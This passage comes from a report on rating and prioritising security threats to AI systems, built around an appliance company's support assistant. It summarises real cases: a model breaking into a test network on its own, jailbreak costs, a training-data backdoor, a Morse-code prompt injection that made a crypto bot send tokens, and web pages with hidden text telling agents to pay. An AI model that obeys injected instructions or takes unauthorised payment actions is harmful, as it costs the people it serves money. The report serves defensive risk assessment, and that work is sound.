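| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The median cost fell by about 60% between a model released in September and one released in November. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had in April become the first model to complete a much weaker test network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute estimated that this network would take a person 20 hours.

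Three conditions of the test would have lowered the $168 cost of the attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real attacker would have to get past the public model's safeguards, and might then face defenders who cut off the intrusion halfway.

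That last cost may not protect anyone for long, because an attacker pays it only once. If a jailbreak costs $14,000 and keeps working, attacking one network would cost $14,168, but attacking 100 networks would cost $140 + $168 = $308 each. Developers can raise the cost per network again by finding and blocking the jailbreak early.

The result also undermines RAND's way of grading attackers, in which budget, time and skill rise together. A run's cost and duration fit easily within the amateur class, but an amateur with $168 could not have hired someone to break into a hardened network. An attacker who rents a model can get that skill without a larger budget or more time.

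### Whether cost rises with the layers

Sorting these results by the layers of the AI Security Pyramid of Pain gives a partial test of its order.

| Layer | Attack and date | Access assumed | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, data integrity | Network break-in, 2026 | Extra starting access, no defenders | $168 | Network compromised |
| 1 and 5, data provenance | Poisoned web data, 2023 | None at the developer | $60 | 0.01% of an image dataset exposed |
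| 1 and 5 | Training backdoor, 2025 | Documents accepted into training data | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger |
| 4, adversarial input detection | Jailbreak, 2024–25 | User of the model | 10 minutes to over 7 expert hours | Answers on biological misuse |
| 4 | Jailbreak, 2026 | User with a toolkit | $58 to over $14,000 | Harmful answers, or no jailbreak found |
| None | Partial extraction, 2024 | Paying customer | Under $20 | One layer of two small models |

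Cost doesn't rise steadily with the layer. Within layer 4 alone, costs vary more than a hundredfold, and the cheapest entry from a layer near the top costs about the same as the cheapest jailbreak. Cost seems to depend more on who built the model and what access the attacker starts with than on the layer.

This is a weak test because the outcomes differ so much, from altering some captions to taking over a company's network. The layers for tools and TTPs also have no entries. Ward and colleagues originally described how much difficulty each countermeasure causes, so a fair test would compare the effort an attack takes before and after a team adds each defence. The safeguard figures come closest to this, but they come from two different models. The order is therefore unproven, and a team has no good reason to copy it into its effort scores.

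The December test also suggests that AI may be making it cheaper to gain access to a company's systems, which would lower the cost of reaching the model files at the base of the pyramid.

### AI and the cost of changing methods

The original pyramid put tools and TTPs at the top because attackers found them slow to replace. Virtualization Review's *Pyramid of Pain and AI* argues that AI is making the bottom of the pyramid less useful to defenders. Attackers can use AI to rewrite scripts and fake sign-in pages and set up new domains, so almost every attack looks new. The article advises defenders to concentrate on attackers' behaviour because that is likely to stay the same. But it also says that AI lets attackers adopt new techniques very quickly. If so, the tools and TTPs at the top are becoming easier to replace too.

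There is a good case that AI models reduce the effort of building attack tools. Constantin reports that in the December test the models built or repaired their own tools as they worked, which the institute had not seen on its test networks before. An attacker with such a model loses little when a defender learns to recognise one program, because the model can build or modify another.

The best evidence on techniques comes from Anthropic's records of misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, the older counterpart of ATLAS for attacks on conventional systems. Every action fitted an existing category. The most common techniques barely changed between the two halves of the year, and the median account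 used 16 techniques in both. But the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%.

This supports the reply that attackers with AI still follow familiar steps, so detection rules for those steps remain worth having. It doesn't show that the steps are hard to change, since attackers may have kept to them because they were working. The perfect fit is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the analysts were sorting actions into the catalogue's categories. They acknowledge that the catalogue has no category for an AI agent that chains the steps together and decides what to do next. One espionage group that used such an agent got the maximum risk score, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts.

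Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and they say that better detection may explain some of the rise in risk. Their most useful finding for estimating effort is that an attacker's technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score. Low- and mid-skill attackers also increasingly used models for live operations inside networks. A team that gives a threat a low ease score only because it requires expertise should look for other obstacles, such as access or the need to stay unnoticed.

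Some attacks are starting to take more effort. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries per success instead of 2 or 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection, but gives no figure. These are the developer's own tests, and a new model protects only the products that switch to it.

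Open-weight models lower attackers' costs further, because anyone running one can cheaply remove its trained refusals. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that they trail the best closed models by about seven months on the AI Security Institute's weaker test network. The cost of an attack measured with safeguards off therefore roughly forecasts what an attacker might pay later, when there are no safeguards to defeat. The institute cautions that the narrowing gap does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in performance.

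Human estimates of difficulty may not carry over to AI attackers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were almost flat, at 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top grade, elite. The grades therefore separated the extremes, but between them they were a poor guide to where the models would fail.

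### Ease scores for the support assistant

The appliance company's team can now score its five threats. It gives each threat points for the Common Criteria factors, then converts the resulting band into an ease score, from 5 for basic to 1 for beyond high. The team chose this conversion itself, and all the figures are illustrative.

| Threat | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total | Ease score |
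|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Refund instruction in an email | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B. False help article | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 3 |
| C. Tampered model file | 4 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 23 | 2 |
| D. Classifier extraction | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 3 |

**A scores 5.** Anyone can send an email, and the attacker needs no special knowledge or equipment. Even if defences let only one message in seven succeed, the attack would take less than a day.

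**B scores 3.** Writing a false article is easy, especially with AI, but the attacker also needs an account that can submit articles and some idea of what the staff will approve. They may have to wait weeks for an opportunity.

**C scores 2.** The company takes its model file from one named supplier, so the attacker has to get into that supplier's files and change the model without breaking it. Publishing a malicious model is much easier, and *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* mentions more than 100 found on Hugging Face in early 2024. But a model published by someone else would not reach this company.

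**D scores 3** because the work is simple but slow. If the attacker needs 5,000 labelled emails and can send 100 a day without attracting attention, collecting them takes 50 days.

C's score is the least certain. If the work took two months instead of one, C's total would be 26 and its ease score would be 1. If a rented AI agent let a merely proficient attacker do the work in a week, the total would be 1 + 3 + 3 + 10 = 17 and the ease score would be 3. The team keeps C at 2 because the December result came from a network without defenders, but it should write the range of 1 to 3 beside the score.

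E has no attacker, so the team rates how often it happens and gives it a 4. On its scale, 5 means every month and 4 means several times a year, which is how often the company launches a product. The team should label this number as a frequency so that nobody mistakes it for an effort rating.

### When to estimate again

An effort score describes one system on one date. Some changes should make the team return to it immediately:

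- **Access changes.** If the company let any customer submit help articles, B's access points would fall from 4 to 0, its total to 10 and its ease score would rise to 4.
- **Someone publishes a working attack or tool.** The cost of a repeat then replaces the cost of the first attack.
- **The company changes a model, supplier or defence.** This can move a score in either direction.
- **A test removes a condition that had kept a score low.** For C, this would be a cheap break-in against active defenders, or one by an open-weight model.

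The scores also need an expiry date, since attackers' tools improve without any such event. In February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. In November 2025, it had estimated 8 months. At the faster rate, the length grows by a factor of nearly six in a year (2^(12/4.7)) and about 1.6 in three months. An annual review would therefore be too slow for threats limited mainly by the attacker's skill or time, such as C, and a quarterly one seems more reasonable. Threat A needs less frequent review because its score is already at the maximum.

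## Rating impact and combining it with effort

An ease score measures how easily an attacker could carry out a threat, but not how much the company would lose. The appliance company's team therefore needs an impact rating for each threat and a way to combine the two numbers.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security teams usually sort harm into three kinds. A loss of confidentiality means someone learns something they shouldn't, such as a customer's address. A loss of integrity means data or actions are wrong, as when the assistant pays a refund nobody approved. A loss of availability means people can't use the system, for example because an attacker has flooded it with long emails.

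Scoring methods grade these harms differently. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz use one scale from 1, a negligible drop in quality, to 5, a catastrophe such as a leak of personal data or a complete bypass of the model's safety rules. CVSS, the standard 0 to 10 severity score for software flaws, rates each kind of harm separately as none, low or high. Version 4.0 has two sets of these ratings, one for the system that has the flaw and one for any other systems affected. OWASP considers the second set particularly important for agents, because a compromise often spreads through an agent's tools to other systems.

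Financial loss has no category of its own. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses AP2, a Google protocol that lets AI agents shop and pay on a person's behalf, and had to fit six attacker goals into the three kinds of harm. It counts an unauthorised payment as a loss of integrity and a blocked payment as a loss of availability. This is reasonable, but it doesn't distinguish a false refund of $20 from one of $20,000. A team should write down what each level of its scale means in money or in people affected, or two raters may give the same number to very different losses.

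The people who run a system can usually rate impact best, because the same failure matters more in some products than in others. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) ask them in *FRAME* questions such as how severe it would be if an attacker made the model give a wrong output for a chosen input. Privacy attacks ranked unusually high for an email malware filter because of regulation and the sensitivity of the emails. They ranked much lower for a model that scores product reviews.

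### One message, two outcomes

On 4 May 2026, a user of the social network X obtained 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot built into X. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the user reportedly first sent the wallet a membership token for Bankr, a service whose bot carries out transactions on request. The user then asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it to the bot. The decoded message told the bot to send the tokens to a particular address, and the bot did so. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

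Grok only decoded a puzzle and posted the answer, which would have been harmless if nothing had acted on its reply. The loss occurred because a second system accepted public text as a payment order and had permission to pay. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet sent in morse* (2026) reports that the membership token appears to have widened the wallet's transfer privileges. It also reports that an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers left that block out when they rewrote the agent.

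A Bankr developer said 80% of the funds had come back. If the rest stayed lost, the final cost would be $30,000 to $40,000. A team rating a similar threat should still use the full amount stolen, because nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer without the recipient's cooperation, and the next thief may not cooperate.

An attacker doesn't need to know in advance which systems can send money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency. Such a page might cause an agent with a wallet to lose money, but a chatbot that can only summarise the page might just produce a strange summary.

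### Impact ratings for the support assistant

The team rates its five threats from 1 to 5. Like the rest of the example, the ratings are illustrative.

| Threat | Main harm | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| A. Refund instruction in an email | Integrity: the company pays refunds nobody approved | 4 |
| B. False help article | Integrity: many customers act on a false answer | 4 |
| C. Tampered model file | All three: malicious code could read customer records, order refunds or stop the assistant | 5 |
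| D. Classifier extraction | Confidentiality: a competitor or fraudster has a copy of the classifier | 2 |
| E. Drift after a launch | Availability: customers wait while staff move tickets to the right queue | 2 |

These ratings depend on how the company uses the assistant. If the assistant only drafted refunds for an employee to approve, A might fall to 2. D is low because the company doesn't sell its classifier. A company whose only product was the classifier might rate the same theft 5.

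### STRIDE-AI: likelihood times impact

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz combine the two ratings by multiplying them:

Risk = likelihood × impact

Impact and effort are both rated from 1 to 5. A combined score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and 5 or below is low.

Their likelihood scale measures how easy an attack is, not how often anyone tries it. A 1 means the attack needs significant resources and has no public tools, as with poisoning a model's weights. A 5 means automated tools let someone with minimal expertise carry out the attack, as with direct prompt injection. The support assistant's ease scores can therefore serve as the likelihoods, although E's score is a frequency.

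| Threat | Ease | Impact | Product | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 20 | Critical |
| B | 3 | 4 | 12 | High |
| C | 2 | 5 | 10 | Medium |
| E | 4 | 2 | 8 | Medium |
| D | 3 | 2 | 6 | Medium |

A is exactly on the threshold for critical, which the paper's text sets at 20. A figure caption instead puts critical above 20, which would limit it to threats rated 5 for both likelihood and impact. The paper's chatbot trial follows the text. Prompt injection was given a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5 before defences were added, and the resulting score of 20 was classed as critical.

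After they added defences, the likelihood fell to 2 and the score to 10. The impact stayed at 5 because an injection that got through could still do as much damage. The score only halved even though the attacks' success rate fell more than fivefold.

The bands also limit how high a rare disaster can score. A threat with the highest impact and the lowest ease gets only 5 × 1 = 5, so a team that works down from the top of the list may never reach it. C is close to this case. The team is unsure whether C's ease is 1, 2 or 3, so its score could be 5, 10 or 15, which would put it anywhere from last place to second.

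### AIVSS: a software score plus agent factors

AIVSS is an OWASP scoring system that adds factors for AI agents to a CVSS score. A CVSS 4.0 base score combines the six impact ratings with five ratings of how hard the flaw is to exploit:

- whether the attacker can work over a network
- how complex the attack is
- what conditions must already hold
- what privileges the attacker needs
- whether a user has to do something

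A CVSS score comes from a calculator rather than a short formula that can be worked through by hand. The calculator looks up the combination of ratings in a table that experts have ordered by severity, then adjusts the result. The score therefore already mixes effort with impact before AIVSS adds anything.

Aviv and colleagues used AIVSS version 0.5 to score 48 threats to AP2. In one, an attacker plants misleading text where a shopping agent will read it, before the customer signs the payment order. For example, the text in a merchant's catalogue could be that a $50 camera needs authorisation for up to $80. If the agent relies on this text, it prepares an order with the higher limit, and the customer's signature on that order is valid.

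The first step is to calculate the CVSS score. The attack works over a network, is simple and needs no privileges. It has a high impact on integrity, both in the agent and in the payment systems beyond it, and no impact on confidentiality or availability. These ratings give a score of 8.3.

Each of ten agent factors then gets a rating of 0, 0.5 or 1. Autonomy, tool use, memory, changing identity and contact with other agents get 0.5 each. Unpredictability, planning, awareness of context and opacity get 1 each, and self-modification gets 0. The sum is 5 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 = 6.5.

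Version 0.5 averages the two numbers and multiplies the result by a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor. The threat multiplier here is 0.97 because researchers have demonstrated the attack but nobody has used it in the wild. The mitigation factor is 1 because Aviv and colleagues assumed there were no defences.

AIVSS 0.5 = (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 × 1 = 7.178, or 7.2

AIVSS uses the same bands as CVSS, so 7.2 is high (7.0 to 8.9). But it is lower than the starting score of 8.3, even though the agent factors are meant to represent added risk. Averaging lowers the score whenever the sum of the factors is less than the CVSS score. For another threat, in which an attacker reuses a signed payment order, the score fell from 8.9 (high) to 6.3 (medium), or to 6.7 (also medium) when several agents could reuse the order at once.

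The current version, 0.8, uses a different formula. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates it to 19 March 2026. It makes the CVSS score a floor and uses the agent factors to fill part of the gap between that score and 10:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS 0.8 = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

Reliance on natural language has also replaced planning in the list of factors. If the misleading catalogue scores 1 for language, as it did for planning, its factors still add up to 6.5.

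Uplift = (10 − 8.3) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 1.07

AIVSS 0.8 = (8.3 + 1.07) × 1 = 9.37, or 9.4

The same threat is now rated critical, although the attack has not changed. An AIVSS score is therefore hard to interpret without its version number.

The new formula also bunches scores near the top. OWASP works through ten example risks whose CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four bands. After the uplift, seven are critical and three are high. OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equivalent, so a team following this advice would rank seven threats equally at the top. Part of the bunching comes from the examples, which are OWASP's core risks for agents and assume weak defences or none.

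The largest uplift is from 2.1 to 7.1, for an attacker who slowly changes the goals of a long-running assistant. OWASP's advice for large uplifts may be more useful than the score. OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because fixing the original flaw would do little. For threat A, this would mean limiting what the refund tool can pay.

The mitigation factor is 1 for weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the team has tested. The maximum score of 10 falls to 6.7, or medium, if an assessor judges the defences strong. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and expects to adjust it when it has data from real deployments.

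OWASP also warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal and that teams should not average them. The same objection applies to the formula's inputs. Nobody has shown that full access to tools increases risk twice as much as limited access, or as much as a full rating for opacity, but the formula adds the ratings as if both were true.

### FRAME: feasibility, success rates and impact

FRAME uses evidence about how often attacks succeed. It covers attacks on machine learning models, such as evasion, poisoning and extraction, and calculates a risk score for each in four steps.

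1. **Feasibility.** The system's owner answers questions about one chosen attacker, such as how much feedback the attacker gets from the model. FRAME converts each answer to a number from 0 to 1 and multiplies the numbers for all the conditions an attack needs. It then puts the products on a logarithmic scale and stretches them so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.
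2. **Success rate.** FRAME looks up published results for the same attack on similar systems. If there is no exact match, it averages looser matches and gives them less weight.
3. **Likelihood.** This is feasibility × success rate. If an attack can be either digital or physical, FRAME combines the two likelihoods as 1 − (1 − digital) × (1 − physical).
4. **Risk.** This is likelihood × impact × 10, with a maximum of 10.

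Equation 5, which calculates impact, appears to contain a misprint. It multiplies together (1 − severity) for every kind of harm the attack does. An attack that does two harms with severities of 0.8 and 0.5 would therefore get an impact of 0.1, while a milder attack with severities of 0.2 and 0.1 would get 0.72.

| | Serious attack | Milder attack |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
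| With a leading "1 minus" | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 | 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 |

The equation as printed gives the milder attack seven times the impact of the serious one, and a harm of maximum severity would reduce the whole risk score to zero. According to the text below the equation, impact should rise with the number and severity of the harms, so a leading "1 minus" seems to be missing. The formula for combining digital and physical likelihoods has that form, as did the impact part of CVSS 3.1. The mistake is probably only in the printed equation, because the attacks that most worried the system owners are at the top of the published rankings.

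The correction raises the serious attack's risk score from 0.6 to 5.4. With a feasibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 75%, the attack has a likelihood of 0.6, so its corrected risk is 0.6 × 0.90 × 10 = 5.4.

Shapira and colleagues also show how a defence can change the ranking. Their example is the model that scores product reviews for an online shop. In the top-ranked attack, someone submits many versions of a review and watches which ones the shop displays highest. When the defence is adversarial training, FRAME multiplies the attack's old score by the success rate that published studies report after retraining, which is 30% here.

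| Attack | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion by trial and error | 5.984 | 1 | 1.795 | 4 |
| Evasion using a substitute model | 5.593 | 2 | 1.678 | 5 |
| Slowing the system, guided by its response times | 2.849 | 3 | 2.849 | 1 |
| Slowing the system, using a substitute model | 2.737 | 4 | 2.737 | 2 |
| Model extraction | 2.682 | 5 | 2.682 | 3 |

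Retraining does nothing against the last three attacks, so they move up the ranking even though they are no more dangerous than before. A team that kept using the old ranking would keep testing for a problem it had mostly fixed.

The adjustment counts the success rate twice, however. The old score already includes the success rate before retraining, so the new rate should replace the old one instead of multiplying the whole score. Feasibility and impact can't exceed 1, so the old success rate must have been at least 60% for the old score to reach 5.984. Replacing that rate with 30% gives a new score between 1.8 and 3.0. The attack would keep first place only if its old success rate was below about 63%, so Shapira and colleagues are probably right that it drops, although perhaps not as far as they calculate.

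Published success rates are better than guesses, but they are probably too high, because researchers have more reason to publish attacks that work than attacks that fail. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications in FRAME's dataset, so a text-based support assistant would have fewer close matches. C would be even harder to rate, because its success depends mainly on breaking into a supplier, which research on attacking models doesn't measure.

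Because the first step stretches each system's feasibility scores, the most feasible attack on every system gets a 1, even if it is hard to carry out. A score of 6 for one system may therefore not mean the same as a 6 for another. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an organisation with several models could score each one separately and merge the results into one list. For the support assistant's classifier and language model, such a list might rank an attack too high just because the other attacks on the same model were even harder.

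### Expected yearly loss

The company's finance director can't compare these scores with the price of a defence because they aren't amounts of money. The team can calculate an expected annual loss for each threat by multiplying the estimated probability that it causes a serious loss in a given year by the size of that loss. These figures are illustrative too.

| Threat | Yearly probability | Loss | Expected yearly loss | Rank by loss | Rank by product |
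|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2% | $5,000,000 | $100,000 | 1 | 3 |
| A | 30% | $300,000 | $90,000 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 10% | $400,000 | $40,000 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 60% | $50,000 | $30,000 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 10% | $100,000 | $10,000 | 5 | 5 |

Each probability reflects how easy the attack is, whether anyone tries it, and whether the company stops it in time. Anyone could send the email in A, but a $300,000 loss would take about 1,000 false refunds of $300 each before the staff noticed. The drift in E happens several times a year, but the team usually corrects it cheaply. The 60% is the chance that it goes on long enough to cost $50,000 at least once in the year.

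C moves from third place to first. A's probability is 15 times C's, but its ease score is only 2.5 times as high. C's loss is almost 17 times A's, and its impact score is only 1.25 times as high. The scores understate both differences, but they understate the difference in loss far more, so A scores twice as high as C even though its expected loss is 10% lower.

### Cox's critique of risk matrices

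The risk analyst Tony Cox made the general case against such scores in a 2008 critique of risk matrices, which are grids that assign a rating to each combination of likelihood and impact. The STRIDE-AI bands form such a matrix. Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, often less than 10%. It can also give the same rating to very different risks. In the example, C, D and E are all rated medium, although C's expected loss is ten times D's.

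A matrix can even give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Cox found that this problem is worst when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, and that a matrix can then do worse than a random choice. The support assistant's threats partly fit this pattern, since the most likely (E) has the smallest loss and the least likely (C) has the largest. But the products do much better than chance, putting eight of the ten possible pairs in the same order as the expected losses. Both mistakes involve C, the threat with the largest loss, which is in the wrong order relative to A and B.

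Multiplying ordinal scores causes much of this trouble, because any other rising numbers would describe the five impact levels equally well. Keeping the ease scores as they are and changing only the numbers for the impact levels gives these products:

| Numbers for impact levels 1 to 5 | A | B | C | D | E | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 8 | A, B, C, E, D |
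| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 40 | 24 | 32 | 6 | 8 | A, C, B, E, D |
| 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 | 150 | 90 | 200 | 9 | 12 | C, A, B, E, D |

C can rank third, second or first even when nobody's assessment of any threat changes. In the bottom row, each level is about three times as bad as the one below. This is closer to how the losses are spread, so the row gives the same order as the expected losses. A team that insists on multiplying should define its levels by such ratios. Leaving the top level open to discussion would be better still, because losses of $2 million and $50 million could both be rated 5.

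Expected loss can understate a disaster. In 98 years out of 100, C would cost the company nothing, but in the other two it would cost $5 million, which might bankrupt it. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that gives severe outcomes more than proportional weight. It then simulates many possible outcomes to show the extremes as well as the average. This suits a bank or a hospital with good records. A small team would have to guess most of the inputs, and the simulation can't make those guesses more accurate.

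### When simple scores are the better choice

C's first place also depends on a guessed probability. Its expected loss exceeds A's only if its yearly probability is above $90,000 / $5,000,000 = 1.8%. At 1.5%, C's expected loss would be $75,000 and A would rank first again. Nobody can estimate the chance of tampering at one particular supplier that precisely. C would stay ahead of B at any probability above 0.8%, so the team can be more confident that C ranks in the top two than that it ranks first.

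This uncertainty is the main argument for simple scores. A team that writes "2%" may forget that someone made the figure up, whereas a score of 2 out of 5 is obviously rough. Scores are also quick to agree on and easy to explain to managers. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which criticises the method, acknowledges that people favour it when they have little or no data. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) adds that simple scores built by adding up factors can beat intuition if someone checks their predictions against what happens, but that organisations often skip this check.

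The defence is strongest when the team doesn't multiply. If one threat is easier than another and at least as harmful, or more harmful and at least as easy, it should rank higher whatever numbers the levels have. By this rule, A outranks B, D and E, and B and E outrank D. That settles five of the ten pairs, although the comparisons with E are looser because its 4 is a frequency. All five agree with the expected losses.

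Four of the five unsettled pairs involve threat C, which is the hardest to carry out but has the highest impact. Better information about C, such as the supplier's history of break-ins or an insurer's figures for similar companies, would therefore improve the ranking more than more precise scores for the other threats.

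## Choosing which assessments to run first

A team with a ranked list of threats must still decide how to test each one and which tests it has the resources to run. Harguess and Ward describe three kinds of assessment: a broad vulnerability assessment, a penetration test of chosen parts, and a red-team engagement that pursues an objective across the whole system. They arrange these as an inverted pyramid, with the broadest at the top and the one closest to a real attack at the bottom.

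### Three depths of assessment

A vulnerability assessment looks for known weaknesses without exploiting them. The testers first list every component of the system, including datasets, model versions and the programs that call the model. They then search sources such as MITRE ATLAS for attacks that have worked on similar components. They scan the data and settings for problems, and review controls such as limits on who can retrain the model. They report each problem with a risk rating and a recommended fix.

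At the appliance company, an assessment might find that the retrieval software is out of date and that a former employee's account can still submit help articles. It would not show whether a false article from that account would get past the reviewers. Harguess and Ward note that this kind of assessment doesn't reveal how weaknesses could combine or how much harm they could do.

In a penetration test, testers attack selected components. They agree on the scope and limits with the system's owners, and usually work on a copy to avoid damaging the live system. They try to exploit the weaknesses the assessment found, using both automated tools and attacks written by hand, and record what a real attacker would have gained. For example, if the assessment found that the system doesn't limit queries, they might attempt model extraction.

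A penetration test can separate real dangers from theoretical ones, although the result is often a matter of degree. If an attack lowers a classifier's accuracy by 10%, someone has to decide whether that matters for the product. The test also misses anything outside its scope. For example, testers who are allowed to attack only the language model won't discover that a refund tool has no spending limit.

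A red-team engagement starts with an objective, such as getting the support assistant to pay $10,000 into a tester-controlled account without the staff noticing. The red team researches the target, then either gains access to the model or builds a substitute to practise on. It develops an attack, launches it while trying to avoid detection, and records the damage and any warning signs the defenders missed. It can use any route within agreed legal and ethical limits, so it might trick an employee into revealing a password and then plant a help article.

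This makes an engagement the best test of how people and software respond together. But a red team needs only one route to its objective, so it can leave many weaknesses unexamined. If it fails, the company learns only that these testers didn't succeed in the time they had. Harguess and Ward advise fixing the problems found in the vulnerability assessment first. This also keeps skilled testers from spending days on flaws a scanner could have found.

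### Matching the depth to the threat

How deep an assessment should go depends on what evidence would answer its question. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that no text-matching rule can decide whether a model is jailbroken, and that reading source code generally can't prove that a server is open to outsiders. Their testing framework, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, checks servers with fixed rules and uses a language model to audit the code and descriptions of tools. It tests agents through multi-turn conversations and models with large sets of jailbreaks, using another model to judge the jailbreak results.

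The same reasoning gives a starting depth for each class of threat.

| Threat class | Where to start | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered files, unknown provenance | Vulnerability assessment | Hashes, signatures and scans provide evidence without an attack |
| Poisoned retrieval store | Vulnerability assessment, then penetration test | Settings show who can submit an article, but only an attempt shows whether reviewers would approve a false one |
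| Adversarial inputs, including prompt injection | Penetration test | Success depends on the wording and varies between runs |
| Model extraction | Penetration test | Testers can measure how good a copy they get from a given number of queries |
| Drift | Performance measurement | There is no attacker to imitate |
| TTPs and chained attacks | Red-team engagement | The harm appears only when several steps succeed in turn |

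*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) similarly recommends matching tests to OWASP's risks. For poisoning, testers search for backdoor triggers. For excessive agency, they give the agent long tasks in which it could pick an unsafe tool or act without a human check.

A prompt injection can fail once and work the next time, so *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (Van Tuyl, 2026) advises testers to log every input and output and to retry each attack. *AVISE* (2026) cites research that found most frameworks for testing language models treat each run as an isolated event. If an injection works 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, testers need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95).

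### Why the highest rank may not come first

A test prevents loss only if it finds a problem and the company then fixes it. The benefit of a test-day is therefore:

Loss averted per day = expected loss × share averted / days

The share of expected loss that a test averts is the product of the chance that the test finds the problem, the chance that the company fixes it, and the fraction of the loss that the fix prevents. If these are 80%, 50% and 75%, the test averts 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 30% of the expected loss. The top-ranked threat can be a poor choice for the first test if the test is slow or a fix is unlikely.

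Organisations fix a smaller share of security problems in AI systems than in other software. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* reports that they fixed 38.4% of the high-risk problems that penetration tests found in AI and language model applications, compared with 77.3% for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. In *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, Cobalt's chief technology officer attributes the gap largely to problems inside the models, which customers often can't fix themselves. The independent Cyentia Institute analysed the data, which cover more than 2,700 organisations. All of them are customers of Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

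Prompt injection may never have a complete fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, but a language model has no equivalent separation, so the NCSC recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks instead. For threat A, the team should already assume that the assistant sometimes obeys instructions in an email, so testing whether the limits on refunds hold would be more useful than demonstrating this again.

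### Spending 11 days

The appliance company has 11 person-days for testing, but all five tests would take 20. The table uses the expected yearly losses from the previous section. The test times are also illustrative, and the calculation assumes that every test prevents the same share of the loss from its threat.

| Threat | Test | Days | Expected yearly loss | Loss per test-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
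| A | Send refund instructions in many wordings and repeat each one | 6 | $90,000 | $15,000 |
| B | Try to get a false help article approved | 5 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| C | Check the supplier's signature and scan the model file | 2 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| D | Query the classifier and train a copy | 4 | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| E | Replay emails from an earlier launch and check the sorting | 3 | $30,000 | $10,000 |

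The team can choose tests by going up the AI Security Pyramid of Pain and stopping when the next test doesn't fit in the time left. It puts B in the first layer because it can check articles in its own store, and C in the fifth because its confidence in the file depends on the supplier's records. The order is B, E, D, A, C. B and E take eight days, and D doesn't fit in the remaining three. The plan covers $70,000 of expected loss.

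That figure depends on where the team puts B and C, which each fit both layers. The plan covers B, C and E, worth $170,000, if both go in the first layer, but only D and E, worth $40,000, if both go in the fifth. Disagreement about how to classify these two threats can therefore change the result fourfold, even though the system and its threats are the same.

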